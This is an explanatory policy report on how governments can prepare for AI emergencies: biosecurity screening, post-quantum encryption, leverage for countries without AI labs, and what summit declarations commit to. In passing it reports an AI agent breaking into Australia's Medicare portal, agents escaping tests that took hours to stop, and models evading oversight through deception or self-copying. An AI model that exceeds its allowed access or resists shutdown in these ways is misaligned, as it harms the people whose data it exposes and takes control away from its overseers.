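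| Screen DNA orders | Software, and staff to check suspicious orders | Months | Many large suppliers screen, but customers may find one that doesn't |
| Stock medical countermeasures | Supplies that expire and need replacing | Months for masks, perhaps a year for a new vaccine | Stocks exist, mostly for known threats |
| Keep services running without computers | Drills, paper forms and spare equipment | Weeks for paper procedures, years for manual controls | Uneven; Sweden and Taiwan have broad civil defence programmes |
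| Support displaced workers | Possibly tens of billions of dollars a year | Weeks if the payment system is ready | Mostly ordinary unemployment benefits |

Protecting model weights should be one of the first measures because it allows more time to put the others in place. It does not stop a rival from developing the same ability independently.

DNA suppliers screen orders by comparing the requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and checking who the customer is. In 2025 researchers led by Microsoft showed that AI could redesign toxins so that screening software missed many of them. They then worked with suppliers to close most of the gap. Screening will probably need repeated updates like this, so a law that set a permanent list of sequences would soon be out of date.

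Even good screening will miss some orders. The first COVID-19 vaccines were approved about 11 months after the virus's genetic sequence was published, which was very fast but still left people without a vaccine for most of a year. Masks and better ventilation work against many airborne diseases, so a government can buy them before an outbreak.

Fallbacks that don't need computers are useful against almost any cyberattack. The Small Wars Journal essay, by a retired US Army officer, recommends that civilian services keep three backups for essential systems, as the army does. A hospital that lost its main system could send prescriptions over a separate local network, by phone if that failed too, and on paper as a last resort. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing and accounting computers of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the US East Coast. The essay suggests that the company had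 planned poorly for shutting down and restarting the pipeline by hand. An AI-enabled attack could hit many regions at once, so a town couldn't count on its neighbours to send help.

Help for displaced workers has to be ready before unemployment rises. If AI put a million people out of work, paying each of them 60% of a $60,000 salary for a year would cost the government $36 billion. The payment system may be as big a problem as the money. In 2020 the US Congress gave unemployed people a flat extra $600 a week, partly because many states' old computers couldn't calculate a percentage of each person's former pay. Governments could upgrade such systems now, without knowing whether AI will destroy many jobs.

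### The cryptography case

Banks, websites and messaging services rely on public-key cryptography, which lets two strangers exchange secrets over a public network. The most common kinds, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, depend on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve in a reasonable time. A large quantum computer could solve them, so NIST has published "post-quantum" replacements that use different mathematics. That threat was expected in the 2030s, but AI models created a different one in 2026.

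By the summer, there were public signs that AI might threaten encryption. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described new attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a weakened version of a widely used cipher. These attacks did not endanger systems in use. In September, Pimpale warned in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026) that AI might break public-key encryption altogether.

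More serious findings stayed private. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, urged the operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. In a joint statement with two other federal cybersecurity offices, the NSA said the advances did "not present an immediate and widespread threat".

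Officials did not name the affected systems. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said he had received a briefing, and he advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected (Tsai, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, 2026).

VandeHei also reports that the administration asked the companies to pause this research, partly for fear that China would steal it, and that it is unclear whether all of them complied. On 8 December the NSA disputed reports that it had requested a pause (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The companies' joint statement, which Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, does not mention a pause. Anthropic and OpenAI said they had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and begun adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.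 They also plan to replace the encryption on their systems by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

### The argument against slowing research

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for helping to found modern cryptography, argued against a slowdown the day before the companies' statement. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports careful disclosure, since defenders need time to make repairs. But she distinguishes being careful about publishing discoveries from making fewer of them. People trust a cipher because many experts have tried to break it and failed, and nobody can assume that a mathematical idea will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If American researchers stop, an adversary may find the same weakness and keep it secret. (Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products,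 though this argument doesn't depend on that.)

The timing also favours more research. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thinks there could hardly be a better time for AI to get good at this work, because the world is choosing new ciphers now. A flaw found this year does much less damage than one found after banks have installed the cipher.

Goldwasser's argument is weaker if adversaries are far behind but good at stealing. Suppose a rival would need three years to find an attack alone but could steal one next spring. An American laboratory that turned a known weakness into a working attack would then bring the danger forward by more than two years, and defenders would learn little, because they already know they have to replace the cipher. It would be reasonable to keep looking for weaknesses, especially in the new standards, while restricting work on practical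 attacks against systems that people still use. The safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI describe seem to do part of this.

### What a prepared state would have had

The US government had prepared more for this than for most AI dangers, because it had been worrying about quantum computers for years. In June 2026 the White House budget office told agencies to submit plans and move to quantum-resistant encryption in phases (Kelley, 2026, *OMB issues instructions for agency migration to quantum-proof encryption*). NIST published a roadmap in October (Dille, 2026, *NIST issues roadmap for transition to post-quantum encryption standards*). An executive order had also moved the federal deadline from 2035 to 2030, and new equipment for national security systems must use quantum-resistant encryption from January 2027 (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

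*Quantum Computing* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors, found that none of 24 large agencies had fully carried out three preparatory steps: getting cryptography experts, setting up ways to list the encryption they used and estimate the cost of replacing it, and planning how to test the replacement. This is the public version of a September 2025 report, so some agencies may have caught up since. Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. In 2024 the White House estimated that the change would cost about $7.1 billion between 2025 and 2035, excluding national security systems.

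A prepared state would have had a complete list of where it used vulnerable encryption, ranked by how long each secret had to last. This matters because adversaries are already copying encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later. If a secret must last x years, replacing the encryption takes y years, and an attack becomes possible in z years, some secrets will leak whenever

x + y > z.

Suppose medical records must stay private for 20 years, replacing their encryption takes four years, and an attack that breaks the old encryption arrives in ten years. A record sent just before the replacement is finished needs protection until year 24 but becomes readable in year 10. Even a record that someone copied today would become readable ten years too early, and no later upgrade can protect that copy.

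It would also have bought systems in which engineers can swap one cipher for another without rebuilding everything. Two days before the NSA's warning, Anthropic published research that weakens the mathematics behind two of the new standards. Goldwasser notes that the attack would need an astronomically large quantum computer, and the companies say it is unrelated to the weaknesses they reported privately. But an agency that spends four years installing a new standard may still have to switch to another one.

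A prepared government would already have decided who could request a pause, what evidence they would need, how long the pause could last, and whether a company could refuse. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. If that is right, the government has more influence over the companies than its published powers give it, but Congress and the courts would struggle to check how officials use that influence.

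### No-regret actions

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, held a forum at the US Capitol in September 2025 with about 80 people from government, industry and research. Its participants disagreed about when AGI might arrive, and even about whether the term was useful, but broadly agreed on the value of "no-regrets" actions, which improve preparedness without needing a confident forecast. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), published in January, sets out six options for the US government:

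- define advanced AI by what it can do, and agree on warning signs
- build the capacity to test models independently
- plan for emergencies and rehearse them in war games
- set up trusted channels through which companies can report incidents
- create a coordination hub, modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center
- work more closely with allies, especially those that make AI chips.

Nearly all of these actions help a government notice a danger and organise its response. They fit well with the high score that coordination gets under the no-regret rule of Mengesha and colleagues. But none would directly repair a water plant or replace a cipher. In the cryptography case, the companies told the government months before the public warning, but agencies still had years of replacement work ahead. A list of no-regret actions should therefore include some repairs, particularly those already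 worth their cost as protection against ordinary criminals.

### Whether defence can keep up with attack

Many security experts think defenders are running out of time. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an alliance of five English-speaking countries' intelligence services, said in a joint statement, "The timeline is not years, it is months" (NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*). In August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, gave a similar warning about hospitals and water plants, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Companies that sell AI for both attack and defence have an interest in giving such warnings, though intelligence agencies have less of one.

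An attacker needs only one weakness, while a defender has to deal with all of them. Imagine a program with 20 serious flaws, of which an attacker's AI finds each with a probability of 50%. If the defender has already fixed a random 90% of the flaws, the chance that the attacker still finds an unfixed one is

1 − (1 − 0.5 × 0.1)²⁰ ≈ 64%.

If the defender fixes 99% of the flaws, the chance drops to about 10%. The defender therefore has to fix nearly all the flaws to get much protection.

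Fixing nearly all software flaws has usually been too expensive, but AI may change that. The companies that signed the August letter said AI was already giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The most reliable method is formal verification, in which engineers write a mathematical proof that a program has a certain property and a computer checks every step. Verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. AI could greatly reduce this work by writing the proofs, which a computer can check no matter who or what wrote them. A proof can rule out a whole class of flaws, including those that attackers haven't discovered yet.

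But a proof covers only the property that someone chose to prove. A proof that a program can't crash with a memory error, for example, doesn't protect against a stolen password or a badly configured network. Hospitals also have to install the corrected software, and an old scanner may never receive it.

Defenders have the advantage of getting the best models first. Bernardi and colleagues suggest using the lag to have the newest models find and fix weaknesses before widely available ones can exploit them. OpenAI did something like this in September when it initially limited Astra's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). A small water company with no security staff is unlikely to be one of those testers, so governments may need to pay someone to run the models for it.

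Defence could plausibly keep up with attacks on new, well-maintained software, but will probably fall behind in old equipment. Defending against biological threats is harder still. An AI system might design a vaccine in a day, but people would still have to test it, manufacture it and give it to millions of others while the disease spread.

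## Planning in countries without a leading AI company

Any government can repair its hospitals' software or replace its own encryption, but the rest of a plan is harder for most governments because the leading AI companies, their staff and often their computers are under another state's jurisdiction. In June 2026, for example, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the direct consequences were minor. If they had been serious, officials would have lost about three months in which to limit the damage.

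### Which parts of a plan survive

A government in this position can still write most of a plan, but some parts will be weaker.

| Part | What the government can settle alone | What depends on another state or a foreign company |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | Which emergencies would hurt its people most | Early signs of which ones are coming |
| Thresholds | Events it can see, such as attacks on its hospitals | Test results for unreleased models |
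| Lead body | Everything | Nothing |
| Powers | Orders to local companies and data centres | Stopping a model that runs abroad |
| Resources | Emergency staff, backups and medical stocks | The best models, for use in defence |
| Rehearsals | Its own response | Whether the developer takes part |

Of all the parts of a plan, thresholds depend most on test results. Without them, a government may have to wait for visible harm, and by then it is too late to start a measure that takes a year. It could partly avoid this by using another country's results. The UK's AI Security Institute publishes many of its own, so a ministry in Portugal or Kenya could promise to start replacing old hospital equipment when a model successfully attacks a particular test network. The ministry would still have no results for models that the institute hasn't tested or written about.

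### Levers over foreign companies

A country with AI data centres on its soil can order their owners to halt a workload, if it has passed the right law. This would help against an escaped agent that had rented computers there, but a developer could move its work abroad. Negele and colleagues put the EU's share of the world's AI computing at about 5%, compared with roughly 75% for the United States. (The underlying data cover only 10–20% of AI supercomputers, so these shares are rough.)

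Most of the chips are also American and come with American conditions. The United Arab Emirates, which could import up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, agreed to align its security standards with those of the US. In November 2026 the US issued rules restricting remote access to advanced American chips and servers, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The rules are aimed at China, but data centre owners in other countries may have to follow them too.

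The EU's best lever is probably its market of about 440 million consumers. Suppose an American developer earns $50 billion a year, 15% of it in the EU. It would lose $7.5 billion a year if the EU closed its market. To avoid that, the company would probably accept a condition that cost it $1 billion, such as reporting incidents within a day and giving European officials early access for testing. It would probably refuse to hold back its best model for six months if the delay cost it $20 billion. If Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea joined the threat and raised the share to 30%, the company would risk losing $15 billion a year, which is still less than the cost of the delay. On these invented figures, threatening to close the market could get governments information about a model but could not persuade the company to hold it back.

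The threat also has to be believable. Closing the market would take the model away from European firms that use it, and the company's own government might retaliate.

Europe also has ASML, the Dutch company that makes all of the extreme-ultraviolet machines used to print the most advanced chips. Nikon and Canon invested billions of dollars in trying to build such machines and failed. The Dutch government blocked sales of these machines to China under American pressure, but restricting sales to put pressure on the United States would be much harder, because ASML depends on American technology and Europe depends on America for defence, cloud services and energy. Export controls are mainly a national matter, so the EU cannot simply order the Dutch to act. Even if everyone agreed, withholding new machines would not affect chips that are already running, so it would be of little use in an emergency.

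Expertise in testing AI models costs much less. AI companies let the UK's institute test their models, presumably in part because they learn from the results. Negele and colleagues think continental Europe has fallen behind Britain in this area, and note that Germany does not take part in important international forums on AI safety. They consider this one of the easier gaps to close, because Europe is short of political will more than experts. However, a company or its government can end an institute's access to the models.

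Intelligence partnerships are harder to judge because most of what they produce is secret. In June the Five Eyes published sensible but familiar advice, which Cyber Daily summarises as installing updates faster, dealing with old systems, limiting access and rehearsing. Australia belongs to the alliance, but there is no public sign that it learned of the Medicare breach earlier as a result, though American agencies may not have known either.

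Joint purchasing is the least tested option. Negele and colleagues raise sharing computing and pooling bargaining power with countries such as Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and India only as questions for further study. Governments that bought AI services together could at least insist on prompt incident reports and notice before a company withdrew a model. Such a contract would not override an order from the company's own government.

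### When an ally restricts access

The United States gave such an order in June 2026, barring foreign nationals from using Anthropic's latest models. ABC News' *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026) reports that a group of cybersecurity executives and experts asked the administration to lift the ban, arguing that the ban could help America's adversaries. Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026) relayed another source's report that even the other G7 members would not get access, but Human Events is a partisan outlet.

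By 27 June the administration had partially lifted the ban, but it now controlled which companies could use the models (Ruwitch and Simon, *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model*, 2026). OpenAI also agreed to let officials screen the users of its new model. In July, CNBC reported that the White House was deciding who would get future models, though an official denied that it approved releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026).

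The full ban was short, but a foreign bank that relied on those models for its security would have needed a substitute immediately. The problem has arisen under more than one president. A Biden administration rule, since revoked, limited how many advanced chips 18 of the EU's 27 members could buy.

### The proposed European preparedness report

*Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations, December 2025) is the fullest study of what a region without a leading AI company should do. A May 2026 paper with the same title is the same text without the executive summary.

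Negele and colleagues define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically useful cognitive work, and think it could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, "or even earlier". They base this on expert forecasts and on a check for obstacles to further progress. The computing power used for training had been growing about fivefold a year, and better methods had made each unit of it about three times as effective every year, for a combined gain of about 15-fold a year. They found no sign of a sharp slowdown before 2030. They stopped gathering evidence in November 2025, so the possibility of AGI arriving before 2030 deserves more weight now than it did then.

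Their main recommendation is that the president of the European Commission should order another report. A lead author with political standing and technical credibility would have about six months to answer three questions:

- How can Europe gain economically from AGI without depending on others?
- How can its institutions and societies prepare for rapid change?
- How can it help to keep the world stable?

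Commissioning a report could delay action, but researchers who recommend one argue that mistakes would be very expensive, since hundreds of billions of euros' worth of data centres could prove wasteful if the technology changed. Their model is Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness, though a year later the EU had fully implemented only 43 of its 383 recommendations.

The researchers do not say what any of this would cost. The report itself would be cheap, even if its experts earned several times a normal EU salary, as they suggest. Twenty people on €400,000 a year would cost €4 million for six months. The measures the report recommended might cost hundreds of billions of euros.

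Some of the work can start before there is a lead author. The researchers suggest sorting uses of AI by how much control Europe needs over them. Armies, intelligence agencies and critical infrastructure would probably need European systems, while less sensitive users could buy foreign ones with guarantees of continued service. A small country could draw up a similar list in a few weeks. The researchers also ask whether certain events, such as a model working reliably on its own for a month, should trigger faster decisions. The EU would have to agree on this procedure beforehand, because decisions on tax and foreign policy generally require unanimity. Hungary once used its veto to delay €18 billion in aid for Ukraine.

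### Europe's computing plans

In July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for seven "gigafactories", data centres with at least 100,000 advanced chips each. It is offering €10 billion and hopes to attract another €20 billion from private investors (McNeil's *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026)). On 30 November its special envoy for industrial AI, Jim Hagemann Snabe, presented a much broader plan. The EU now wants to triple its share of the world's AI computing to 15% by 2030, and estimates that keeping up in AI will cost around €500 billion, including minerals and energy (NewsIreland.EU's *EU launches €500bn AI push as Dublin defends US tech* (2026)). Commission President Ursula von der Leyen expects companies to provide most of the money.

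There are good reasons to doubt that this will work. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) reports that only about €1 billion of the gigafactory money was committed when bidding opened. The chips will still be American. Electricity can cost two or three times as much in the EU as in the US or China. Permits for a new data centre take about 48 months on average, so a company that applied today would get its permit around the target date. The seven gigafactories would have at least 700,000 chips in total, while OpenAI alone expected to have more than a million by the end of 2025.

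Tripling Europe's share of the world's computing power by 2030 is also difficult when other countries are adding capacity. If the world total doubles every year for four years, it will grow 16-fold. To triple its share, Europe would have to increase its own computing power 48-fold, or about 2.6-fold every year.

Snabe argues that the winner will be the society that is best at using AI responsibly, whoever has the most powerful models. If he is right, missing the 15% target might not matter much. But his argument depends on secure access, because a factory that runs on American AI is exposed to American restrictions. Ireland, which hosts many US technology companies, wants Europe to remain open to "trusted partners". Von der Leyen warns that relying on foreign AI would leave Europe's progress "at the mercy of others".

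### The proposal for an Australian crisis plan

Under Australia's crisis framework, each kind of disaster has a lead minister, a coordinating department and a national plan. ANAO, the national audit office, counts 14 hazards in the 2024 version, and AI is not among them. The closest hazard is a cyber incident, which the framework defines as an event affecting the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems or data.

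In Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan*, Emily Grundy and Greg Sadler of the charity Good Ancestors object that a model could coach someone through making a biological weapon without doing any of these things. Officials who treated this as a cyber incident would call the wrong people and follow the wrong instructions. Grundy and Sadler want the government to:

- add AI incidents to the framework and write a dedicated plan for them
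- introduce emergency officials to AI developers, data centre operators and safety experts before a crisis
- agree who may authorise each response, such as restricting a model or rolling back a service
- set up lines of communication with other governments, especially the United States
- rehearse incidents that spread from one sector to another
- make sure that the law on critical infrastructure covers the main AI data centres.

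The Australian government decided in December 2025 to handle AI incidents within its existing framework. After the Medicare breach, it ordered a review by the prime minister's department (PM&C), the *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*. The review found that Australia's procedures worked well for malicious hacking but were "not designed to identify and respond to novel incidents of this kind". Officials were unsure how novel the breach was, so they did not consider its wider implications early on. This supports Grundy and Sadler, particularly since a break-in at a data portal should have been an easy case for a cyber plan. However, the review's remedy seems milder than a dedicated plan. It recommends that the agencies responsible for each hazard reassess their existing plans.

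On 10 November the government said it had accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. It also announced an AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for breaking safety rules, refusing independent checks of their models or failing to report cyber incidents quickly. This goes further than the review, which asked the government only to "consider" mandatory reporting.

The reporting duty may be more valuable than the crisis plan, because even an excellent plan would have gone unused from June to September. The duty will be harder to enforce in Australia than in the EU, since Australia's market is much smaller. PM&C recommends encouraging AI companies to do research and training in Australia, partly to give the government more leverage. That would bring some staff and computers under the regulator's jurisdiction, although a government that has worked hard to attract a company may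 hesitate to fine it.

### Building, borrowing or bracing

Countries without a leading AI company have three broad strategies, which they can combine.

| Strategy | Cost | What would make it fail |
|---|---|---|
| Build domestic AI | Around €500 billion for the EU's whole programme; far too much for most countries | The US withholds chips, investors stay away, or the leading companies pull further ahead |
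| Secure access through an ally | Little money, but possible concessions on trade, security or regulation | The ally keeps its best models for itself |
| Concentrate on resilience | Staff, backups and new equipment, much of it worth having anyway | A disaster is too big to absorb, or attackers have far better AI than defenders |

The case for a country building its own models depends on how much it matters if they are slightly behind. Negele and colleagues estimated that European models trailed the best American and Chinese ones by six to 12 months. That lag would be tolerable for most office work. But if AI doubled the pace of progress at the leading companies, a nine-month lag would amount to 18 months of progress at the old pace. A European model might then be good enough to keep a ministry running during a ban but too weak to defend it against the newest attacks.

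Resilience is the safest place for a small country to start, because no ally can withdraw it. New Zealand's cybersecurity agency, the NCSC, tells organisations to replace or isolate old systems and to install updates automatically where this would cause little disruption (*How to Act Now to Prepare for Frontier AI*). Australian agencies received similar advice and were assured that they did not need the most advanced models to stay protected (iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*).

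That assurance may be too optimistic. In October, researchers used AI to find serious flaws in a programming language that many Australian government websites relied on, and officials took several sites offline to fix them. Australia needed somebody friendly to have a frontier model and share what they found, though it did not need its own. Domestic resilience also does little to stop a pandemic that starts abroad.

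Most governments should therefore spend first on resilience, negotiate for access to the best models, and keep a fallback in case they lose that access. An open-weight model on the government's own computers would be some months out of date, but nobody abroad could switch it off. A ministry could test the fallback by disconnecting its foreign AI services for a day each year and seeing what stops working.

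## What summit declarations commit governments to and what they omit

A country without a leading AI company can ask the developer's home government to warn it about an escaped agent or to help stop one, but nothing obliges that government to respond unless the two have agreed on it beforehand. Since 2023, leaders have issued declarations on AI in Bletchley Park, Seoul, Paris, New Delhi and Paris again. None of them is legally binding. For somebody writing an emergency plan, six questions matter about each:

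- Does it place duties on developers?
- Does it give governments information?
- Does it set thresholds?
- Does it arrange emergency communication?
- Does it settle who can halt a system?
- Does it include dates or checks?

### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the EU endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", through deliberate misuse or because people fail to control them, and that governments should study these risks together.

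The Bletchley Declaration's promises are much weaker than its description of the danger. The countries that agreed to it resolved to identify, understand and "as appropriate act" on the risks of frontier AI. They agreed that developers have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but only encouraged them to be open about how they would manage dangerous abilities. Each country could choose policies to suit its own circumstances. The only plan with a date was to meet again in 2024.

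A smaller group that did not include China discussed testing. *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement by the summit's chair, records that leaders of ten countries and the EU, along with executives from companies such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, recognised the importance of working together on it. Four major developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had not yet given the UK's institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

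### Seoul, May 2024

At the next summit, the leaders of ten countries and the EU issued a short declaration, and ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued a longer statement. Australia's government reprints both in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The United States signed both, and China signed neither.

The ministers' statement is more useful to planners because it describes particular dangers. A model could meaningfully help someone, such as a terrorist group, make or use chemical or biological weapons, or it could evade human oversight, perhaps by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers planned to work with companies and researchers on thresholds at which such risks would become severe, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the following summit in France.

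The UK government's announcement, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, described this as countries agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds. That reading is generous, because somebody still had to write the proposals and the governments then had to consider and accept them.

Sixteen companies, including Zhipu from China and G42 from the United Arab Emirates, made firmer promises in the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and others joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the summit in France, setting out the level at which it would consider risks intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below that level.

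Only one summit text contains a promise to stop developing a model. Each company that makes this promise sets its own thresholds, judges whether a model has crossed them, and can rewrite them later, as Anthropic did when it dropped hacking from its policy.

### Paris and New Delhi, 2025 and 2026

Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), from the February 2025 Paris summit, did not include the threshold proposals. It mainly covered AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. It applied only to civilian AI, so it would not cover an emergency that began with a military system.

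Down To Earth's *AI Summit 2025* (2025) counted 58 countries that signed the summit statement, including China. Two days after the summit, Climate Action's *Leaders from Government, Business and International Organisations make Commitment to Sustainable AI* (2025) put the total at 61, plus the EU and the African Union Commission. The United States and the UK refused to sign, for different reasons. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that too much regulation could kill the industry. The British government complained that the statement lacked practical detail on global governance and did too little about national security.

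In February 2026 more than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration in New Delhi that emphasized spreading the benefits of AI. It supported voluntary projects, such as a charter on wider access to AI resources and a shared collection of tools for making AI trustworthy. It did not set thresholds or arrange emergency contacts.

### The Paris Call, November 2026

In September 2026, after AI agents had broken into several organisations' systems that summer, leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The United States, China, the UK and France were not among the signatories. The leaders wanted companies to accept mandatory testing and independent evaluation before releasing a model. They also asked UN members to explore creating an institution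 that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". This is closer to an emergency mechanism than anything in the summit declarations, but the leaders did not promise to set it up.

President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted the meeting that produced Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) on 9 November. It contains the most detailed promises of any of these declarations. The full text in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) has several that would be useful to a planner:

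- Developers will disclose what their models can do, their limitations and their known risks.
- Developers will have ways of shutting down models they control, "including during training and internal use".
- The signatories will build a common framework for evaluating models and publish the findings that are not sensitive.
- Policymakers will offer confidential channels to whistleblowers and protect them from retaliation.

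The shutdown promise would cover tests like the one that OpenAI's agents escaped from. OpenAI signed it less than four months after taking about five and a half hours to stop those tests. But the signatories set no limit on how long a shutdown may take and gave no government the power to order one.

Other promises depend on arrangements that may not exist. Signatories commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, but this has little effect in a country whose authorities have done neither. They call rapid alert systems essential, but on cooperation between countries they commit only to recognising the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

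The number of signatories grew quickly. The first list, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), had six countries and ten companies. The Dutch list a day later added Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK and omitted the Japanese company Sakana AI, for a total of nine countries and nine companies. By 23 November, Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders.

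In the French and Dutch copies, the signatories agree that results in "verification" are urgent, but the Canadian copy omits that word. The difference may be left over from an earlier draft. None of the copies describes how anyone would verify that the signatories are keeping their promises.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. Of the six companies in the White House accord, only Anthropic and OpenAI appear on the Canadian and Dutch lists. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power.

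### How the texts compare

| Text | Duties on developers | Information for governments | Thresholds | Emergency communication | Who can halt a system | Dates or checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Encouragement only | Encourages openness | None | None | Not mentioned | Another summit in 2024 |
| Seoul governments, 2024 | Encouragement only | Possible sharing, "as appropriate" | Proposals to come | None | Not mentioned | Proposals before the 2025 summit |
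| Seoul companies, 2024 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | The published framework | Each company sets its own | None | The company | Frameworks before the 2025 summit |
| Paris, 2025 | None | None | None | None | Not mentioned | None for safety measures |
| New Delhi, 2026 | None | Voluntary sharing of tools | None | None | Not mentioned | None for safety measures |
| Paris Call, 2026 | Disclose risks and be able to shut models down | Public findings, and better incident reporting in principle | None | A mechanism to explore | The developer | None |

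The Bletchley and New Delhi declarations are the only ones that both the United States and China endorsed, and they place very few demands on developers. China did not endorse the Seoul texts, the United States did not endorse the 2025 Paris statement, and neither joined the Paris Call. With so few cases, this pattern could be chance, but negotiators who want both countries to sign will probably have to accept a weaker text or a much narrower one.

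An empty cell in the table may mean that nobody raised the subject, not that somebody refused. The Bletchley text doesn't mention who could halt a system, and there is no public sign that anyone proposed a clause on it, so a planner could reasonably raise it at the next meeting. The American and British decisions in 2025, however, were refusals. The American and Chinese absence from the Paris Call falls somewhere in between, since the Call remains open to new signatories and the UK and Japan joined within a day.

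### From safety to access and back

The summits' names partly reflect a shift in emphasis. The AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park was followed by the AI Seoul Summit, the AI Action Summit in Paris and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. In Seoul, leaders treated innovation and inclusivity as goals equal to safety. By 2025 the main subjects were economic opportunity and access, and they remained so in New Delhi.

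There were decent reasons for this. Most countries had no part in the Bletchley meeting, and many worry more about missing out on AI than about losing control of it. Access can also help with safety. A scientific panel advising the UN points out that models can be less safe in some languages, such as African languages and Caribbean creoles, and that local testers are best placed to discover these problems. But cheaper computing power from the New Delhi projects would not help a ministry learn whom to contact about an escaped AI agent.

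The Paris Call returned the emphasis to safety. Its signatories mention loss of control, growing autonomy and the need for evaluation methods to keep up with the models. At Bletchley, countries had already noted AI's "rapid and uncertain rate of change". But none of the declarations calls for plans in case AI can do most intellectual work, or automate AI research, within a few years.

That omission affects what governments prepare. A government that expects steady progress can wait until the next summit to set a missing threshold. But if AI took over most AI research, a year between summits might bring as much progress as several years did before, and governments would need an agreed way to meet at short notice.

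### What the declarations achieved

Defenders of these declarations can point to results. The UK and the United States announced testing institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit. Countries at the summit also backed the scientific review that became the *International AI Safety Report*. In Seoul, leaders agreed to build a network of institutes, so specialists in different countries now know each other and compare methods. If a ministry later sets a threshold based on a hacking test, it can use results from the UK institute instead of starting from nothing.

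Governments can also agree to non-binding texts quickly because parliaments don't have to ratify them. Companies can sign them too, and voluntary promises can later become law. California's SB 53, for example, now requires large developers to publish a safety framework, much as companies had promised in Seoul.

The Seoul promises offer a rough test of what makes a declaration work. Companies had a specific task and a deadline, the Paris summit. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published frameworks or drafts in the first ten days of February 2025, just before the summit. Anthropic and OpenAI had policies before Seoul, so the promises don't explain every company's policy, but the timing suggests that the deadline had some effect. Governments had the same deadline for proposing thresholds, but they stated only an "ambition" to meet it and made no one responsible, and they let it pass without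 agreeing on any.

The declarations were less useful in the emergencies of 2026. Australia and the United States had both signed at Bletchley and Seoul, but this did not help Australian officials when an OpenAI agent broke into their Medicare portal in June, because neither government had promised to tell the other about such an incident. The same month, the United States barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's latest models, four months after endorsing a declaration about spreading access to AI.

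The institutes and their international network have also dropped "Safety" from their names. The UK institute replaced it with "Security" in 2025, the US institute became CAISI, and the network now uses "Measurement, Evaluation and Science" instead. Testing has continued, and the UK institute has since produced some of the best public evidence on AI hacking. But a government can change the purpose of an institute that rests on a declaration whenever its priorities change.

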